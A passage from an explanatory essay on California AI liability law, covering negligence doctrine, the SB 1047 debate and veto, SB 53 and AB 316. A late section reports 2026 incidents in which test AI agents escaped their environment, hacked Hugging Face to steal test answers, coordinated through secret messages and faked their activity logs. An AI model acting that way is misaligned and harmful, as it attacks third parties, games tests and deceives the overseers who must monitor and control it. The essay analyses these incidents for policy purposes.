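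Hand also ruled, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires. He held tugboat owners responsible after two barges sank in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios that would have brought them the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

An essay in the magazine Noema suggests that young industries may escape liability too easily. It argues that developers are liable under present law only if they neglect well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A company that runs all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable when someone gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers expected those safeguards to fail. Opponents of SB 1047 feared that the lack of settled practice would make the duty impossible to satisfy, but if the essay is right, it makes the negligence standard easy to meet. Which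 view is right probably depends on how willing a court is to follow *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that a company can be negligent even when it follows industry custom.

Strict liability would remove the need to decide how much care is enough. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) concludes that strict liability is preferable in the near term. Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) examines what negligence can offer by shifting attention from the characteristics of AI systems to the people who design, test and maintain them.

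Ketan Ramakrishnan gives negligence a qualified defense in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. In the article's abstract, posted on The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan argues that only negligence is broad enough to cover the main ways a developer might cause serious harm, including using a model internally, failing to secure its weights and releasing it openly. Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. In the example above, Hand's test counts the public's $2 billion in favor of release. A strictly liable developer would compare the damages it might owe with its own profits, and might withhold a model that was worth releasing.

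### Would compliance have been workable?

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It considered the bill halfway between the original and the version it had proposed in July, and thought companies like itself could meet the compliance burden. It valued the requirement to be honest about safety protocols because some developers still had none and others were vague about theirs. It also welcomed tying liability to the quality of a company's protocol, because this would give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk.

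Anthropic's reservations mostly concerned enforcement before any harm occurred. Auditors would have had to check compliance with every requirement, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care, under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. Anthropic feared that poor rules could shift the focus of audits away from safety, and called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". It expected the burdens to be manageable if the state showed restraint. The endorsement was cautious, but it came from a company that would have had to comply and had refused to support the July version of the bill.

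Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September that employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement backing the bill. The statement called it "feasible and appropriate" for those companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. The signatories included the head of legal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They did not speak for their employers, and OpenAI opposed the bill.

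Bengio and colleagues had gone further in August, calling the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that it required no license and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. But other academics warned Newsom in the open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* that the bill was "fraught with unintended consequences".

### Open-weight models and innovation

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Li argued in early August that the bill's shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would devastate open-weight development, because nobody would build on a program that someone else could delete. She expected students and university researchers to suffer most. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the requirement applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer still controlled it.

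The bill's text at the time gave the firm some support. As Brookings explained, the shutdown requirement applied to derivatives only if they were under the developer's control, but it applied to "a covered model" without that condition. The final amendments added the condition for covered models.

Andreessen Horowitz was less convincing about start-ups. It argued that many had raised more than $100 million from investors, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model. It also suggested that anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law. Brookings attributed this claim to a misreading of the definition of "developer". Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a response to the open-source community's concerns.

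The more durable objection was that the bill would indirectly hurt small companies and universities, which can use advanced models because large companies give them away. Lofgren warned, in a statement published by House Science Committee Democrats, that liability for later misuse would lead the large companies to stop. She cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended monitoring them. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo still feared that the bill would favor closed models and entrench the largest firms.

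Bengio (2024) replied to Li on 15 August in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office had helped arrange. He supported open source but did not think it was good in all circumstances. He wrote that people were already using one open model to produce child sexual abuse material on a massive scale, and that its developer could not take the model back. He accepted that compliance would be demanding for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He thought a democratic process should decide how much risk to accept, because otherwise the most reckless company would decide.

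The duty would have made some open releases harder, as its supporters intended. A developer whose tests showed no serious danger could have published its weights much as before. If a model was dangerous once someone removed its safeguards, a jury might have found open release careless. Brookings noted that this burden would have been new only to the extent that negligence law did not already impose it. Lofgren's worry is strongest for models between these two cases, where a cautious legal department might have blocked a release that a court would have allowed.

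### Should Congress have acted instead?

On 21 August, OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to state regulation of frontier models. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the necessary expertise, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener responds that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the Attorney General's role but objected to California being in charge of them rather than to what they required.

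Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill, before they had seen the amendments. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined the opposition and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported. Lofgren and Eshoo, two of the eight, acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had improved the bill. They had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but thought the federal interest was stronger here. They preferred to prevent attacks with biological and other such weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They also said that a developer could release an open model in another state and Californians could still download it.

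Bengio and colleagues had already argued that the bill would reach any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. Andreessen Horowitz considered this reach a constitutional defect. The firm noted that the text required no connection to California, and argued that a state may not burden interstate commerce out of proportion to the local benefits. It relied partly on opinions from a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's pork rules, although the Court rejected the challenge to those rules.

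Bengio, a supporter of the bill, preferred federal rules but described Congress as gridlocked. Anthropic said much the same in its August letter and suggested that California could use NIST's guidance to draw on federal expertise.

The argument that SB 1047 would contribute to a patchwork of state laws depends partly on how much the bill added to existing law. Negligence is already state law, so a developer with customers across the country already faces different courts and juries in each state. A duty of reasonable care would have changed that very little. The requirements for audits, published protocols and 72-hour incident reports could have added to the patchwork, because other states could have demanded their own versions with different rules and deadlines.

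## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what does California require now?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but he rejected the argument that states should leave frontier AI to Congress. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He also thought developers should adopt safety protocols and "bad actors" should face severe, enforceable consequences.

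### The reasons he gave

Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computation used to train them. He thought the law should be based on a system's actual risks. He argued that a smaller, specialized model might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In his view, it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", which seems to mean evidence about where AI capabilities are heading. He pointed to guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, was preparing, and to studies of threats to California's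 infrastructure that his agencies had begun.

Newsom did not mention reasonable care, liability or the Attorney General's powers, though much of the summer's debate had been about them. The veto is therefore poor evidence of what he thought about the duty of care. He may have had no objection to it, or he may have disliked it but chosen to argue on other grounds.

Wiener replied in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor was criticizing the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He said he would have welcomed the governor's suggestions while the bill could still be amended, a reasonable complaint, since it had used a computing threshold for months. He also called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped to craft it. This argument was less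 convincing, because Newsom was asking for evidence about the risks themselves, and the researchers' support showed only that experts took those risks seriously.

### Was model size the wrong test?

If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is a law that covers both, but the veto left California without a law for either. Newsom's objection justifies a veto only if false confidence in a partial law would do more harm than having no law, and he gave no reason to believe that it would. He also warned that the bill might curtail useful innovation, but a law that also covered small models would have burdened more companies.

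Newsom's point about deployment applies better to software that screens job applicants or approves loans than to catastrophic risks. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can use an ordinary chatbot, so the danger depends much more on what the model can do than on where a company has installed it. His objection to the bill's fixed requirements was stronger, because a developer whose covered model only summarized documents would still have needed a protocol, a yearly audit and a way to shut the model down. But the duty of care would have required little of that developer if the model posed little risk.

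If the law depended on a model's actual risk, even the smallest developers would also have to do some testing to learn whether it applied to them. With a compute threshold, a company can estimate before training starts whether its model will be covered. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes such thresholds as simple and clean, "albeit imprecise".

Better evidence for Newsom's view came in June 2025 from experts he had asked for advice when he vetoed the bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted that much of the progress in newer models came from computing power used while answering questions, which a training threshold does not count. They also took DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that developers needed less computing power than before to reach the same performance. Models below a fixed threshold would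 therefore become more capable each year. But the report called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised policymakers to keep the ability to change both the numbers and what is measured.

Newsom then signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. The Legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it might need another law to deal with them. SB 53 is also harder to adapt, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the Legislature to pass, whereas a state agency could have revised SB 1047's operation counts itself. Newsom's objection to SB 1047's threshold applies at least as much to SB 53, so it probably does not fully explain the veto.

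### From the expert report to SB 53

Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the expert group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In its report, the group took no position on any particular bill and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so the state would rely on them to design precautions and publish information about them, while outsiders would check what the developers published. The group therefore favored third-party evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

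The group also took a broader view of evidence than Newsom's message might suggest. Bommasani and colleagues counted modeling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm, and remarked that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. They accepted that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or compensation, but none of their eight principles calls for a duty of care.

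On 9 July 2025, Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53, which he had introduced in January, to follow these recommendations. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the bill as building on "trust, but verify". Another release from his office said the bill would write into law safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

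Legislators narrowed the bill considerably before the final votes. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
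- limited some of the reportable incidents to those that actually caused harm.

Under the last change, for example, the final law requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, even though a thief who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards. One amendment broadened the law instead, lowering the number of casualties that makes a risk "catastrophic" from 100 to 50. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in discussions, but Wiener's staff would not say who had asked for which edit. The removal of the audits is the hardest change to reconcile with the expert report, because outside checking was the "verify" half of its approach.

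The Assembly passed SB 53 57 to 7, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that resembles SB 1047's safety and security protocol. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its tests for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

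| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, or of large fine-tunes of them | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million of annual revenue |
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage of specified kinds, or comparable harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of a specified kind |
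| Duty of care | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm | None |
| Release ban | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down training and all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly after actual harm; within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
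| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 contains no general duty of care. The closest wording is in the findings, where the Legislature states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Findings can help a court interpret a statute, but the Attorney General cannot enforce this finding. Under the law's actual duties, developers must write and publish plans, follow their own frameworks, file reports, tell the truth and protect whistleblowers.

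The duty to follow the framework fills a gap that Bommasani and colleagues had identified, which was that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. A large developer in California that does so now violates the law. But SB 1047 required the plan itself to satisfy reasonable care, and SB 53 sets no comparable minimum. A company that promises little therefore has few commitments to keep, and the main pressure on it to promise more is criticism from people who read the framework.

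SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, as the hypothetical company that skipped a two-week biological test shows. If the company had revenue above $500 million and its framework included the test, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for its failure to follow the framework, compared with up to $20 million under SB 1047. Falsely claiming in public to have run the test would be a further violation. If the framework had never mentioned the test, skipping it would not have violated SB 53, however careless the decision was.

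### What negligence law still asks

That careless release could still be negligent. Section 5(c) of SB 53 preserves duties and remedies under other law, so developers still owe ordinary care under Civil Code section 1714, though it is uncertain how far that duty extends to strangers injured by someone else. Plaintiffs can also use the documents developers must now publish. If a company's framework described a test as essential, it would be awkward for the company to argue to a jury that a careful developer would not have run it.

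California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46 (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025). The bill became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), with an effective date of 1 January 2026 (EPIC, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*).

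AB 316 makes only a small change. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) knew of no defendant who had used this defense successfully. It cited the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him. Under AB 316, plaintiffs still have to prove every element of negligence. Opponents feared that the bill would keep out evidence about how an AI system had behaved, but the final text expressly allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In the hypothetical pathogen case, AB 316 would barely help the families, because the company would blame the killers rather than the model.

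Another bill, SB 813, concerned how much outside certification should count in such lawsuits. It first offered a form of civil immunity for certified models. By June 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it offered a rebuttable presumption instead, under which a court would have presumed the developer of a certified model not liable unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The final version reportedly made a voluntary audit relevant but not conclusive, which would give an audit much the same role as the four factors in SB 1047.

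### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked another company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that the agents had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed break-ins by their own models.

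At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" largely explains why. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third category requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing in the published accounts suggests casualties or damage on that scale.

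The remaining category makes the official's conclusion less certain. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The research organization METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of this kind. The category excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit false logs. The state could still argue that the incident did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the statute does not define how large an increase is material.

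Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the vetoed bill required a report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is harder to know whether the bill would have prevented the attack, because the agents escaped during internal testing and some of the bill's safeguards applied only once a developer used a model for something beyond training and reasonable evaluation. Its requirements for a protocol, cybersecurity and shutdown applied earlier, and they might have helped a careful developer contain the agents better.

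Mandatory audits could also have given the state a fuller account. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to check the company's compliance with the law even if the company objected.

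Newsom's office answered the criticism by noting that he had signed SB 53, which it said was "designed to be updated". Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, Bonta could ask whether the company had followed its own framework, which must cover the risks of internal use.

Hugging Face could in principle sue for negligence, and AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents had acted autonomously. The suit might still fail if Hugging Face had lost only money, such as the cost of investigating and repairing the breach. Claims for purely financial losses after the California gas leak failed for that reason.

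### Proposals to strengthen the law

By late August, OpenAI was asking California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had earlier opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its change of position makes stricter reporting or testing rules more likely to pass, but a company can support such rules without accepting a general duty of care.

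Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September, with recommendations due on 16 November. The recommendations cannot by themselves impose a duty of care on private developers, because that would take a statute or a court decision.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) called SB 53 a "critical first step". They thought California needed more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to the possibility that AI will come to automate AI research entirely. They added that much depends on decisions the state makes now, such as how detailed a framework has to be. Several of them, including the lead writer, Scott Singer, had worked on the 2025 expert report, so their support for its approach is unsurprising, but their criticism of the reporting rules carries more weight.

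Ziosi and colleagues write that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53. By that description, both states rely on disclosure and verification, and neither adds a general duty of care. President Trump has issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. Wiener responded in February 2026 by proposing SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The order does not repeal California's negligence law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but if Congress replaced only the state's transparency rules, developers would still owe ordinary care under section 1714 unless Congress also overrode state tort law.
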